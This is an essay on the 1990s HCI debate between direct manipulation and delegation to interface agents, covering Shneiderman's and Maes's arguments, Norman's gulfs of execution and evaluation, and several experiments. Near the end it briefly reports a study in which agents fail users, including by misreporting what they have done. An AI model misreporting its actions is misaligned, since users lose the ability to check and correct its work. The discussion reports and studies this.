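# Direct manipulation versus interface agents: the debate over controlling software or delegating to it

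## What the debate was about and who took part

In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, disagreed about how software design should develop. Some wanted better displays and controls so that people could keep operating their software themselves. Others thought there was already too much software and information for people to manage this way, and that they would have to hand part of the work to programs acting for them. In the best-known exchange, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct control and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for delegation, before two conference audiences in 1997.

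Language-model agents have revived the debate. In these systems, a language model plans and carries out several steps with software tools to reach a goal the user has stated. They can do much of what agent researchers in the 1990s could only promise, from answering email to shopping, so users now regularly have to decide how much of this work to delegate.

### A week's email, sorted two ways

Direct manipulation is an interface style in which users act on visible objects through rapid, incremental, reversible actions and see the effect at once. Suppose someone has a few hundred unread emails. A mail program in this style shows the messages in a list, with folder icons beside it. The user clicks to sort the list by sender, selects the forty messages from one mailing list and drags them onto a folder. They disappear from the list when the user releases the mouse button. If it was the wrong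 folder, the user can drag them back.

Direct manipulation was a real change from typing commands. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman pointed out that users of older line-by-line text editors had to type one command to change a text and another to see whether the change had worked. But with direct manipulation the user still starts every step. Mail, for example, stays where it is until the user moves it.

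An interface agent is a program that acts for a user inside ordinary software, on its own initiative and from a model of that user's habits and interests. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described a prototype for email called a "mail clerk". At first it only records what the user does with each message, along with a description of the message (its sender, recipients, subject keywords and whether the user has replied). When a new message arrives, the program compares it with the stored ones, takes the closest few (five, say) and picks the action they best support, giving closer matches more weight. It also computes its confidence in that prediction. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it performs the action without asking and adds it to a report that the user can open at any time. The user sets both thresholds,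 and can set them higher for actions that are hard to reverse.

A person with a well-trained mail clerk would return from a week away to find the mailing-list messages already in their folder, suggestions next to some of the others, and the rest untouched. They would then look through the report and correct any mistakes. This is delegation, which means giving a task to someone or something else and letting them work out how to do it. Maes told Edge, an online magazine, that she used the word "agent" to remind people that they were delegating and that the job might not be done exactly as they would have done it.

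The terms were never settled. Maes used "software agent" and preferred to avoid "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent". In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the published record of their debates, she says such an agent differs from ordinary software because it is personalised, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Her MIT colleague Henry Lieberman did use "autonomous", but for a separate idea. In *Autonomous Interface Agents* (1997), he distinguished interface agents, which help a user operate an interface, from autonomous agents, which act without the user's intervention, and complained that people treated the two as the same. By this distinction, the mail clerk is always an interface agent, but it is autonomous only when its confidence passes the "do-it" threshold.

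### The computers of the time

By the mid-1990s, direct manipulation mostly meant a graphical desktop with a mouse, a few windows and, by Shneiderman's estimate, about 40 icons. In 1983 he had already cited Apple's newly announced Lisa and the Xerox Star as examples of the style. Users of the Star printed a document by dragging its icon onto a picture of a printer.

The new factor was the web. Maes told the audience at the January debate that twenty years earlier a computer typically had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. Now the screen was a window onto a network that many people were building at once, without a common plan, and pages could disappear from one day to the next.

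The users were changing too. In August 1995, the MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* reported that stereo and video shops now sold computers, that new owners faced a steep learning curve, and that even experienced users struggled with the daily flood of email and newsgroup messages. The standard illustration was the video recorder blinking 12:00 because nobody in the house could set its clock. Maes opened her 1995 *Scientific American* article, *Intelligent Software*, with it, and the conference press office used it again two years later.

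Working agents, however, were scarce. That press release, CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), described successful examples as "very rare today". Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, could name only two products on sale that were said to contain an agent: Microsoft Bob, a friendly interface for home computers, and Apple's Newton, a handheld organiser. Agents appeared more often in advertisements and in company videos about the future. Much of the argument therefore concerned software that few people outside the laboratories had been able to try, which is a reason to be cautious about confident claims from either side.

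### The people

Shneiderman headed Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory and had written *Designing the User Interface* (1987), which was about to reach its third edition. He wanted the field to be a science in which researchers measured how long people took to learn a task, how fast they then did it and how many mistakes they made. He and Christopher Ahlberg had built FilmFinder, which showed about 1,500 films as coloured dots on a single screen and let users filter them with sliders. Ahlberg turned the approach into a commercial product, Spotfire.

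Maes had a background in artificial intelligence. After a doctorate in Brussels in 1987, she worked at MIT with Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky on autonomous robots, then moved to software and founded the Media Laboratory's Software Agents Group. Maxims followed the mail clerk; it worked alongside the mail program Eudora and showed its suggestions in an extra column. Next to it came Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bargained over second-hand books and CDs for their owners. Maes also had a commercial stake in agents through a company she had helped to found, first called Agents, Inc. and later Firefly, which recommended films and music by matching each user with others of similar taste.

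Jaron Lanier, who according to Open to Debate originated the term "virtual reality", was the fiercest opponent of agents. He called the idea "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation* and criticized it again in *My Problem with Agents*, a piece for *Wired* that named Maes and Nicholas Negroponte as the proponents he had in mind. He took no part in the staged debates of 1997, though Maes answered him by name when she debated. He recommended Eudora as an example of software that encourages people to be smart and autonomous.

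Negroponte, a founder of the Media Laboratory, was the best-known promoter of agents, largely through his columns in *Wired*. According to Lanier, he called agents the "unequivocal" future of computing in those columns. Maes and Kozierok credited Negroponte's 1970 work and the computer scientist Alan Kay with introducing the idea of delegating computer tasks to agents. Negroponte also influenced direct manipulation. One of the systems that Shneiderman held up as a model of it in 1983 let users fly over maps and data with a joystick, and its developers attributed the basic idea to Negroponte.

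Donald Norman, a psychologist, is harder to assign to one side. He wrote an early theoretical account of direct manipulation with Edwin Hutchins and James Hollan. By 1994 he was at Apple, and in *How might people interact with agents* (Norman, 1994) he assumed that agents were here to stay. He expected the main difficulties to be social rather than technical, above all whether people would feel in control.

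In 1999, after the debates, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a paper that tried to move beyond them. It set out principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, using Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings, as an example. In this kind of design, called mixed initiative, either the user or the software may take the next step, and each can override or correct the other.

### How it came to a debate

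Shneiderman named and outlined the idea of "direct manipulation" in May 1981, in a one-paragraph abstract titled *Direct manipulation* (Shneiderman, 1981), though he later dated the term to 1982. He published the full statement in the magazine *Computer* in August 1983. Two years later, in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman credited him with the term and set out to explain why such interfaces work.

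The agent side became more active a decade later. Maes and Kozierok presented the mail clerk in 1993. In July 1994 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, ran a set of articles on intelligent agents, including Norman's essay, a conversation with Minsky, and Maes's "Agents that reduce work and information overload". *Scientific American* published an article by Maes in 1995, and Lanier's attack dates from about the same time. Maes mentioned in the Edge interview that she and Lanier also had an exchange on the "Brain Tennis" pages of HotWired, the online arm of *Wired*.

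Maes and Shneiderman had already appeared together in 1995 on the panel *Dealing with complexity* (Riecken, Maes and colleagues, 1995), whose subtitle was "uniting agents and direct manipulation". The organisers used "versus" instead of "uniting" in 1997.

### The two debates of 1997

The first debate took place at IUI 97, a conference on intelligent user interfaces held from 6 to 9 January. The attendees built the kind of system Shneiderman distrusted, and he thanked Angel Puerta, one of the organisers, for taking enough care over his concerns that he felt comfortable coming. The moderator, Jim Alty, gave each speaker 15 minutes for an opening statement and 5 for a rebuttal, followed by about half an hour of questions and 5 minutes each to sum up. Shneiderman showed videos of his laboratory's systems in his opening statement, while Maes, who had brought no videos, described her agents. One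 audience member asked whether the future held a "Shneider-Maes". Other questions were about speech, cockpits and medical systems where mistakes are dangerous, and users who cannot see the screen.

Maes and Shneiderman debated again at CHI 97, the field's main annual conference, held in Atlanta from 22 to 27 March. The organisers expected about 2,500 people at the conference. Jim Miller of Apple moderated the debate. Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997) announced it in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, promising a balance between serious discussion and entertainment. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts from both debates in its November and December 1997 issue, which is the version people usually cite. Most of it follows the January debate.

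The two speakers disagreed less in person than in their written statements. Maes's statement in the CHI programme repeats passages of her *Scientific American* article almost word for word, including the prediction that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". In January, though, she had told the audience that agents were not an alternative to direct manipulation and that a program with an agent still needed a good interface. Shneiderman welcomed what he called the new Pattie Maes and offered to be her partner. When she suggested that they had both changed, Alty moved to the last question "before they start kissing".

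They had not settled everything, and Lanier had conceded nothing. The questions that divided the three of them were these:

- Can users tell beforehand what a program will do if it keeps learning and acts on its own initiative?
- How much control, meaning the power to start, steer, stop and undo what the software does, can people give up, and over which tasks?
- What happens to the people who delegate? They may gain time and attention, or lose skills, or (Lanier's fear) trim their own habits to suit the program.
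- Should software ever present itself as a person or character, with a face, a name or a voice?
- When an agent gets something wrong, who is responsible for it?

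## The case for direct manipulation

Shneiderman doubted that people could predict an agent that kept learning and acted on its own initiative, but his case for direct manipulation began with software that people liked. In 1983, he observed that most users tolerated or resented their computer systems, while a few programs, such as full-page text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc, and video games, had fans who wanted to show them off. He set out to find what these programs had in common.

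### Three properties and a tenth of a second

*Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (Shneiderman, 1997) lists three properties of direct manipulation. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay in view. The user drags things or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect immediately.

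Keeping things in view gives users less to remember. Shneiderman distinguished "semantic" knowledge, such as knowing that you can move a sentence by marking its ends and copying it elsewhere, from "syntactic" knowledge, such as knowing which key does the copying. Semantic knowledge makes sense and carries over from one editor to the next, and people rarely forget it. Syntactic knowledge is arbitrary, and people learn it by rote and forget it without practice. Shneiderman was using half a dozen editors a week at the time, and complained that "K" kept a file in one and killed it in another.

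Replacing typed commands with physical actions prevents syntax errors. Ben Shneiderman's favourite example of direct manipulation was driving. To turn left, a driver rotates the wheel to the left and watches the view change. Many office systems of 1983 worked more like a car whose driver had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then another command to find out where the car was.

Users who can undo an action can find out what it does by trying it, and small steps let them catch a mistake before it gets worse. The 1983 list also says that people should be able to start with a few commands and add others as they gain confidence, a fourth item that the 1997 list leaves out.

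In the January debate, Shneiderman put the response time for every action at 100 milliseconds. At ten updates a second, someone dragging a slider sees the display change while their hand is still moving, and can tell which movement caused which change. If each update took two seconds, they would have to stop, wait, and compare the new screen with their memory of the old one. Ahlberg, Williamson and Shneiderman wrote in *Dynamic Queries for Information Exploration* (1992) that users need instant results to feel in control and to sense that they are causing what they see. The researchers did not vary the delay in their experiment, so it gives no reason to prefer 100 milliseconds to, say, 200.

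### FilmFinder and the yellow lines

Shneiderman's main demonstration in 1997 was the "dynamic query", in which the user searches a database by moving sliders and pressing buttons while the results change on the screen. In *Dynamic queries, starfield displays, and the path to Spotfire*, Shneiderman (1999) described how FilmFinder came about. He asked about eight people in his laboratory how they would help someone find a film among 10,000 videotapes. Everyone proposed some form of text, so he suggested a chart with years along the bottom and popularity up the side, and Ahlberg had a prototype by the next morning.

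Each of the 1,500 films is a dot, coloured by type (red for drama, white for action). A viewer with two hours to spare drags the length slider, and the longer films disappear. They can zoom in on recent and popular films, and the titles appear once fewer than 25 dots remain. Clicking a dot opens a card with the cast and director.

The controls also limit one another. In Ahlberg and Shneiderman's *Visual Information Seeking* (1994), a user who picks Ingmar Bergman on the director slider will find only actors from Bergman's films on the actor slider. This stops people from asking for things that do not exist, such as a Francis Ford Coppola film from before 1935. The results can also serve as the next query. In the paper's example, a family narrows the collection to 25 films and opens the card for *Murder on the Orient Express*, then remembers having seen it. One parent wants Anthony Perkins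 and the other wants Ingrid Bergman, so they click both names on the card and get a different film with both actors in it.

The main argument for agents, made by Maes, was that people had too much information to manage by hand. In *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking* (1994), Shneiderman answered this argument directly by offering sliders and overviews as a way to cope with the overload.

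FilmFinder helps people who know roughly what they want, while his other example was about finding something nobody was looking for. According to the University of Maryland's *User Interfaces for Juvenile Justice Information Systems*, his laboratory was designing new interfaces for an information system used by 600 employees of the state's juvenile services department. One display showed 4,700 young offenders as dots, with their age, from 10 to 19, along the bottom and the number of days until the department decided on a treatment plan up the side. The rules allowed 25 days. More dots were well above that limit than the staff had expected.

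The display also showed some odd yellow lines, which Shneiderman's group took for a bug until they clicked on the dots. The dots were all cases from Harford County with the same arrival date and the same charge, possession of narcotics. The police had made a set of drug arrests, and the department had put all those arrested on a treatment plan at the same time. Everyone had therefore waited the same number of days, so their dots lined up across the range of ages.

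Shneiderman told the audience it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. Agents like the ones Maes built look for things their users have shown an interest in, and nobody at the department had shown an interest in rows of identical waiting times. A programmer could not have listed the pattern in advance either, because no one knew it was there.

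This is a good argument against agents that learn from habits, but a weaker one against software in general. A program that flagged large groups of cases with the same county, date and charge would have found the arrests without anyone having thought of drug raids. Spotting the lines by eye also depended on someone having chosen waiting time as an axis. A chart of age against number of previous offences might have hidden them. Still, people had to decide whether the lines were a bug or a discovery, and they could do so in a few clicks because every dot linked to its record.

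### What the experiments compared

Shneiderman wanted measurements, and an experiment from his laboratory provided some. Ahlberg and colleagues recruited 18 chemistry students and had each of them answer five questions about the chemical elements with each of three interfaces. The first had six sliders, for properties such as atomic mass, beneath a periodic table in which the matching elements turned red. The second had the same table, but students typed numbers into a form instead of moving sliders. The third used the same form but showed the results as a plain list of elements, and students had a printed periodic table to consult. The order of the interfaces varied between students.

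| Interface | Average total time for five questions |
|---|---|
| Sliders, coloured table | 412.0 seconds |
| Typed form, coloured table | 709.5 seconds |
| Typed form, text list | 1,093.6 seconds |

Replacing the list with the coloured table saved about 384 seconds, and replacing the form with sliders saved about 298 more. The researchers concluded that the visual display mattered most. Beginners had trouble with the form partly because they looked down to press the return key, and by the time they looked up, the element they were watching for had changed colour.

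On two of the five questions, the sliders were no faster than the form with the coloured table, and students rated those two interfaces about equally. Three students who struggled with the mouse preferred typing and felt they had more control that way, which does not fit well with the theory that dragging things gives people control.

None of these interfaces acted on the user's behalf, so the experiment favours sliders over forms but has little bearing on agents. Williamson and Shneiderman's *The Dynamic HomeFinder* (1992) is more relevant because it tested a modest form of delegation. Eighteen psychology students searched 944 imaginary homes using sliders and a map, paper listings, or Q&A, a commercial program that took questions in English and worked out the search itself. To find two bargains with many bedrooms, students took an average of 58.8 seconds with the sliders, 135.8 with paper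 and 189.9 with Q&A. They rated their satisfaction at 110 out of 140 for the sliders, 84 for paper and 68 for Q&A.

Much of this was due to Q&A's poor grasp of English. When a student asked for the "cheaper house", it listed every house below the average price. Language models have made such failures much rarer, so the timings are a poor guide to how the methods would compare now. Another difficulty the students had is more relevant today. Q&A showed them its reading of each question and asked them to confirm it, yet they often could not tell whether they had asked the right thing. A few rephrased their question several times and answered only when the results agreed. No student had this trouble with the sliders or the paper.

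### From comprehension to responsibility

Shneiderman told the January audience that responsibility would be the central issue of the debate. He argued that if people can see the objects they are working on and undo their actions, they will understand the system and be able to predict what their next action will do. Prediction gives them control, because they can choose the action that leads to the result they want, and it is fair to hold people responsible for what they control.

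The weakest step in the argument is from visibility to understanding, and some of the evidence against it is Shneiderman's own. In experiments he reported in 1983, programmers who had a detailed flowchart understood and debugged a program no better than those who had only the code. He warned that an icon can take as long to learn as a word, and that a familiar picture can lead people to expect operations the program does not offer. Wixon and Good (1987), in *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, pointed out that real direct manipulation systems hid a good deal in menus and under other windows. They suspected that users liked the best of these systems because the tool seemed to disappear while they worked and because it helped them recover from problems. They also suspected that other interface styles could achieve both. They added that if a program is too complicated, displaying everything only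 makes that more obvious.

Shneiderman also claimed that such systems rarely need error messages. *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation* disputes this by citing a message Macintosh users often saw, "An Application could not be found for this Document," which baffled even someone with a year's experience. So visibility helps when designers have chosen the right things to show, and they find out whether they have by testing, as Shneiderman repeatedly advised.

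Users who understand an interface can predict what it will do, provided that "understanding" means knowing what an action does and not how the machine does it. Drivers can predict what turning the ignition key will do without knowing anything about the engine computer. The reverse can happen with an adaptive interface, which changes according to the user's past behaviour. Someone may work out afterwards why a menu has rearranged itself and still not know where its items will be tomorrow. Shneiderman thought that even occasional surprises like this would put people off, because they have to stop, see what has happened and wonder how to get back.

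To control a system, people need to be able to start, stop and undo its actions as well as predict them. A train passenger, for example, can predict every stop but can't control the train. Direct manipulation provides these controls separately from predictability. Predictability gives people the confidence to leave a system running. Asked about cockpits and other places where mistakes are dangerous, Shneiderman replied that pilots and nuclear operators switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what the systems will do, even if those systems might have helped. In an emergency, he said, people can only do what is "rehearsed and predictable".

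He often wrote of the *feeling* of being in control, but that feeling is not enough to support the conclusion about responsibility. A caseworker may feel fully in charge of a display that leaves out the one fact that mattered, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. The inference from control to responsibility works where the control is real, a demanding condition that graphical interfaces do not meet automatically.

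### What the questioners said

One member of the January audience told Shneiderman that his demonstrations seemed "entirely beside the point", because everyone wanted good visualisation, including people who built agents. Shneiderman needed examples of agents doing harm, the audience member argued, and without them his position looked like fear. The objection was fair, since Maes had just described a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the areas likely to interest the user.

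His reply was mostly about designers. He said that words like "smart" and "intelligent" mislead them into leaving out important parts of the interface. He later passed on a leading AI researcher's remark that thirty years of work on automatic planning had been wasted because users liked the plans but wanted to change the parameters, and nobody had given them a way to do it. Both criticisms concern how people had built agents, and a better designer could fix those problems.

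Shneiderman gives a stronger answer in his paper's discussion of Eager, a program by Allen Cypher that watched people work in Apple's HyperCard. When Eager noticed two similar sequences of actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the rest. Cypher tested it with seven people and it did well on two specific tasks, but the approach proved hard to extend, and Shneiderman argued that users soon distrust a program that sometimes guesses wrong. He preferred to let people record a sequence themselves, check it, edit it and run it when they chose. He found it embarrassing that graphical interfaces had been around for 15 years without good tools for this. He had no objection to handing repetitive work to the computer, as long as the user specified the work instead of leaving the program to infer it.

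Maes objected that the web was too large and disorderly to show on a screen, and that designers could not go on adding sliders. Shneiderman's method was to show an overview first, then let people zoom in, filter and call up details, and he thought a screen could hold 4,000 items where most showed 40. The University of New Hampshire's *VTDP Dynamic Queries* gives a guideline that assumes each slider can cut the remaining items to a tenth, in which case five sliders are enough to search 100,000. But this requires data with at least five useful and largely independent scales, such as a film's year and length. Maes had the stronger argument about the web of 1997, because web pages are mostly text, and Williamson and Shneiderman had themselves concluded that for text the problems of dynamic queries outweighed the benefits.

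Another questioner asked how all these pictures would help someone who was blind, or over 65 with a narrow field of vision. Shneiderman called the concern legitimate. He said that direct manipulation had great supporters among people with impaired sight, because it depends on spatial relationships, which blind users are often good at. Given ways to move left, right, up and down, he said, they can get around quite rich spaces. But even if they can, moving through a space one step at a time does not replace taking in thousands of dots at a glance, which was the ability he had built his case on.

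### Adapting below the table

He conceded "half a point," as he put it, and now distinguished two levels. At the interface, users want software they can predict and control. Below it, out of their sight, clever algorithms might adapt freely as long as they did not interfere with the user's predictions. When someone saves a file, for example, the computer makes changing decisions about where on the disk to put the pieces, but the user sees only that the file is saved and that they can get it back.

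Disk storage fits this rule well, but another of his examples, collaborative filtering (the matching of users by taste in Maes's Firefly), does not. The buttons stay where they are, but users come for recommendations they can't predict. At most, Shneiderman could say that users can predict what *kind* of thing will happen. They ask, they get a list, and nothing further happens until they choose from it.

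The last questioner of the day asked whether Shneiderman had taken a step down "the slippery slope toward agentness" once he allowed a system to do anything unexpected by itself. Shneiderman said that he favoured automation that makes people more productive while preserving their sense of control and their responsibility. He admitted that he was "sort of not answering" because he did not want to use the questioner's terms. When asked what he disliked about agents, he went to his closing slide, which called for proper experiments and more attention to interfaces.

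Shneiderman's principles suggest asking whether users can foresee the results they care about, however much the software does by itself. But some very ordinary devices fail this test. At the Atlanta debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it at the time, and nearly all of them came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre, which in this case was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman told the story as a warning about agents, but it is equally a warning about adaptation hidden behind a simple interface.

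The camera's owner would have known where to point it. Whether software is predictable therefore depends partly on who is using it and how long they have used it, so the test cannot permanently sort programs into tools and agents. A person who installed Maes's mail agent yesterday does not know what it will do with a newsletter, but after watching it file forty correctly they will have a good idea, and they can drag the next one back if they turn out to be wrong.

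## A cognitive theory of control: the gulfs of execution and evaluation

Shneiderman's list of properties describes the programs people liked but doesn't explain why those properties helped. In 1985, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, at the University of California, San Diego, tried to explain why they helped and why the same programs could be so tedious. They assumed that an interface feels direct when using it takes little mental effort, and set out to identify what the effort is needed for.

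### Two gulfs

Some of the effort goes into crossing the gulf of execution, the distance between what a user wants to do and the actions the system offers. The rest goes into crossing the gulf of evaluation, the distance between what the system shows and what the user needs to know to judge whether the goal was reached. Designers can narrow both gulfs, but users have to cross whatever distance remains by planning, translating and remembering.

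Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, credited Hollan and Hutchins with the idea of a gulf and illustrated it with bath taps. Someone running a bath cares about the temperature and the total flow, but an older bath has separate hot and cold taps. The total flow is the sum of the two flows, and the temperature depends on their ratio, so warming the water without changing the total flow means turning both taps at once. This difficulty is a gulf of execution, and a single lever solves it. If each tap has its own spout, it is also hard to tell how warm the mixture will be. This is a gulf of evaluation, which a shared spout solves.

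Norman's refrigerator was worse because its separate controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", affected each other. According to the instructions, he also had to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle. After that long, people no longer remember what they changed.

### Distance and engagement

Each gulf has two parts. One is semantic distance, the gap between the concepts an interface offers and the ones the user thinks in. It is small if users can say what they want briefly in the interface's terms. *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992) gives the example of a Macintosh user who wants to delete every file whose name ends in "text" but has no single action for doing so. Displays have semantic distance too. If an operator wants to control how fast a tank is filling but the gauge shows only the water level, the operator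 must work out the rate by comparing readings over time.

Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an action or display and its physical form. It is small when moving a mouse left moves the pointer left, and large when a Unix user has to type "cat" to display a file.

Practice can hide these distances. One expert in the text editor vi said that they only had to think "delete that word" and their fingers typed "dw". Hutchins, Hollan and Norman accepted that this felt direct, but argued that the feeling came from the user's practice rather than the interface, because a beginner would still face the same distance. Directness also depends on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing middle C, since it has a key for that note, but less direct for a musician who wants vibrato.

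Direct engagement is the feeling of acting on the objects themselves. The three authors contrasted two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, the user describes what should happen to objects that stay out of sight, and the interface is a go-between. In a model world, the objects are on the screen and the user acts on them. Direct engagement requires that people can use what the computer shows them as part of their next action. When a typed command lists some files, the names are only text, and the user has to type one again to open the file. A desktop icon shows that the file exists and can also be dragged. The system must also respond quickly, and the interface must be unobtrusive. The authors admitted that they knew little about what produces the feeling beyond these minimum requirements.

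By this account, an agent offers little direct engagement because it is designed to act as a go-between. In a sidebar to a retrospective on the Xerox Star, Jeff Johnson and Teresa Roberts wrote that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or co-worker. They were curious to see which approach people would prefer.

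### One task, seven stages, three interfaces

Norman divided the use of a system into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives what the system shows, interprets it and evaluates the result against the goal. In the gulf of execution, people cross the semantic distance when they form the intention and the articulatory distance when they work out the actions. In the gulf of evaluation, they cross the articulatory distance when they interpret the display and the semantic distance when they evaluate the result. Norman called the seven stages an approximation. He had used four in earlier papers, and he noted that people skip stages, repeat them, or start in the middle when an alarm goes off.

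Suppose someone wants to archive every unopened newsletter more than thirty days old. They could do it in any of three imaginary but ordinary mail programs.

| Stage | Typed command | Mouse | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A tidier inbox with nothing important missing | The same | The same |
| Forming the intention | Archive all mail that meets three conditions | Find the old, unopened newsletters and move them | Have the agent archive them |
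| Working out the actions | Recall the command, its options and their order | Decide what to sort by, which messages to select and where to drag them | Put the request into words |
| Carrying them out | Type `archive --type newsletter --older-than 30d --unopened` | Click, scroll, select and drag, many times over | Type one sentence |
| Perceiving | See "212 messages archived" | See the selected messages leave the list | See "Done! I archived 212 old newsletters" |
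| Interpreting | Work out which messages the conditions covered | Recognise the messages just selected | Work out what the agent took "newsletter" and "opened" to mean |
| Evaluating | List the archived messages and check them | Glance at what is left | Search the archive for mistakes, or trust the agent |

The typed command has a small semantic distance as long as the program has a category for newsletters, because the user can then express the whole intention on one line. The articulatory distance is large, because a beginner would not know to type `--older-than 30d`. The result is only a number, but the rule that produced it is explicit, and a careful user can search with the same conditions before archiving anything.

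The mouse reverses this. Dragging a message to a folder is easy to understand, but there is no gesture for "every newsletter older than thirty days", so the user has to pick out those messages by hand. This is slow, but the user does most of the evaluation along the way, because they see the messages before moving them. If the school bulletin is between two advertisements, they can leave it where it is.

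The agent makes the gulf of execution very small, since the user can state the intention almost as they thought of it. But the agent still has to decide whether a shop's receipts are newsletters, and whether a message counts as opened if the user read it in the preview pane, and the user sees only the total. If it archived the school bulletin, the message's absence from the inbox is hard to notice. To be sure, the user would have to look through 212 archived messages, which is much of the work they were trying to avoid.

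So delegation can shrink the gulf of execution while widening the gulf of evaluation. Part of the gulf of execution may also remain unnoticed, because users leave some of their words undefined. Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, observe that people compress what they want into a brief prompt. They cite studies of charts made with language models, in which the models made consequential choices that users had not specified and did not notice. With a chatbot, the user may just have to try again. An agent can take many steps, some irreversible, before the user can tell what went wrong, as *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) points out.

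### The silent autopilot

Aviation had already provided a much more serious case in 1985, when the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. He thought the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

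Norman concluded that the problem was missing feedback rather than automation itself. In support, he described a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing, but the first officer did not realise it because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. Norman thought designers left out feedback because the automatic equipment worked without it.

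The gulf of evaluation can be wide even when the information is available. The autopilot worked by turning the same control wheel that the pilots used, so the 747's crew could in theory have seen that something was wrong, but they needed something to draw their attention to it. Norman admitted that nobody knew how to do this in general, and that existing attempts tended to nag like a "back-seat driver".

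Delegation widens the gulf of evaluation by default, but a designer can narrow it. The mail clerk's report was an early attempt to do so. Lewis (1998), in *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, found that a wide variety of agent research amounted to automating one of Norman's stages, either of action or of evaluation, and expected more from designs that addressed several stages at once. For instance, an archiving agent could show the user the ten messages for which its confidence was lowest, which would take far less time to check than all 212.

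This still depends on the agent's account being accurate. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to list the ways agents fail people who delegate to them, including by misreporting what they have done. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and users considered the ones they rated as more severe harder to notice. The study did not measure how often users actually missed a failure. But if their judgements are right, people who monitor an agent only casually may miss its worst mistakes.

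### What direct manipulation does badly

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman acknowledged weaknesses in direct manipulation. They thought a script was probably better for repetitive work. Direct manipulation handles variables poorly and has trouble distinguishing a single object from a class of objects. It relies on the user's hand for precision, though the computer could sometimes be more precise. It also gives up the "great power in descriptions" that language offers.

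They considered another limit more fundamental. An interface that matches the way people already think about their work may keep them thinking that way, even though the most exciting promise of computers was to offer new ways to think. Such an interface also does not help someone who does not understand the work.

Norman ran into this last problem with Pinball Construction Set, a program for building pinball games out of parts on the screen. His four-year-old son learned to use it with almost no training, but neither of them could make a good game. Each problem, such as balls getting stuck in corners, was easy to fix, but there was always another. He wished the tools would "do as I am intending, not as I am doing".

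These limits give the advocates of agents their strongest argument, because they remain however well a designer builds the interface. The newsletter task runs into several of them: it concerns a class of messages, it contains a variable (tomorrow, different messages will be thirty days old), and the user will want to repeat it next month. The user needs a way to *describe* the messages once and have the computer find them, and a faster mouse or a clearer icon would not help much with that.

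Scripts, which "Direct Manipulation Interfaces" recommends, can also do that. A saved mail rule would handle the newsletters every month without guessing, which is close to what Shneiderman wanted. The agent's advantage is that the user need not learn how to write rules or define "newsletter" exactly. It could also help with the pinball problem, if it knows more about pinball than its user does. The argument about familiar ways of thinking is weaker support for the agents of the 1990s, because a program that learns by watching someone's habits will mostly reproduce them.

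### What Norman wanted from agents

By 1994, in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman was writing of the "tedium of direct manipulation" and hoping that agents would relieve it. But he did not think they had closed the gulf of execution. An agent could learn by watching its user, or the user could program it in a simple language, but none of the proposals satisfied him, because tasks like scheduling and paying for things depend on other people and events, and even professionals find them hard to program.

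Most of his advice addressed the gulf of evaluation. He argued that people need a conceptual model of the agent to feel in control, an understanding of what it does and why that makes sense in context. They must be able to find out what it has done for them, trace its steps and undo any they object to. The agent must also protect their privacy and get explicit permission before doing anything expensive or unwanted.

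He expected people to want a full account at first and to find it annoying once they trusted the agent, so they should be able to have it report less. But he thought they would always want the full record available, just as many people like to be able to review their bank statements each month even though they seldom find a mistake.

This list is sensible, but some of it is hard to put into practice. A user can move a newsletter back from the archive, but nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read, so an agent has to ask permission before doing anything it can't undo. Norman also wanted both a technical guarantee that the system was under control and reassurance for the user that it was, and he said that people did not yet know how to provide them. Reassurance without the guarantee would make matters worse, because it would give people a reason to stop checking.

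Norman also worried that people would expect too much of agents. People assume that a program that recognises spoken words also understands language, and that a program that seems to have goals of its own understands theirs. Researchers' enthusiasm, manufacturers' advertising and the use of human faces made this worse. In terms of his earlier theory, these users have the wrong conceptual model, so they hand over tasks the agent cannot do and then misread the results. His remedy was to present the agent so that its abilities were shown accurately.

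### How much of this has anyone tested?

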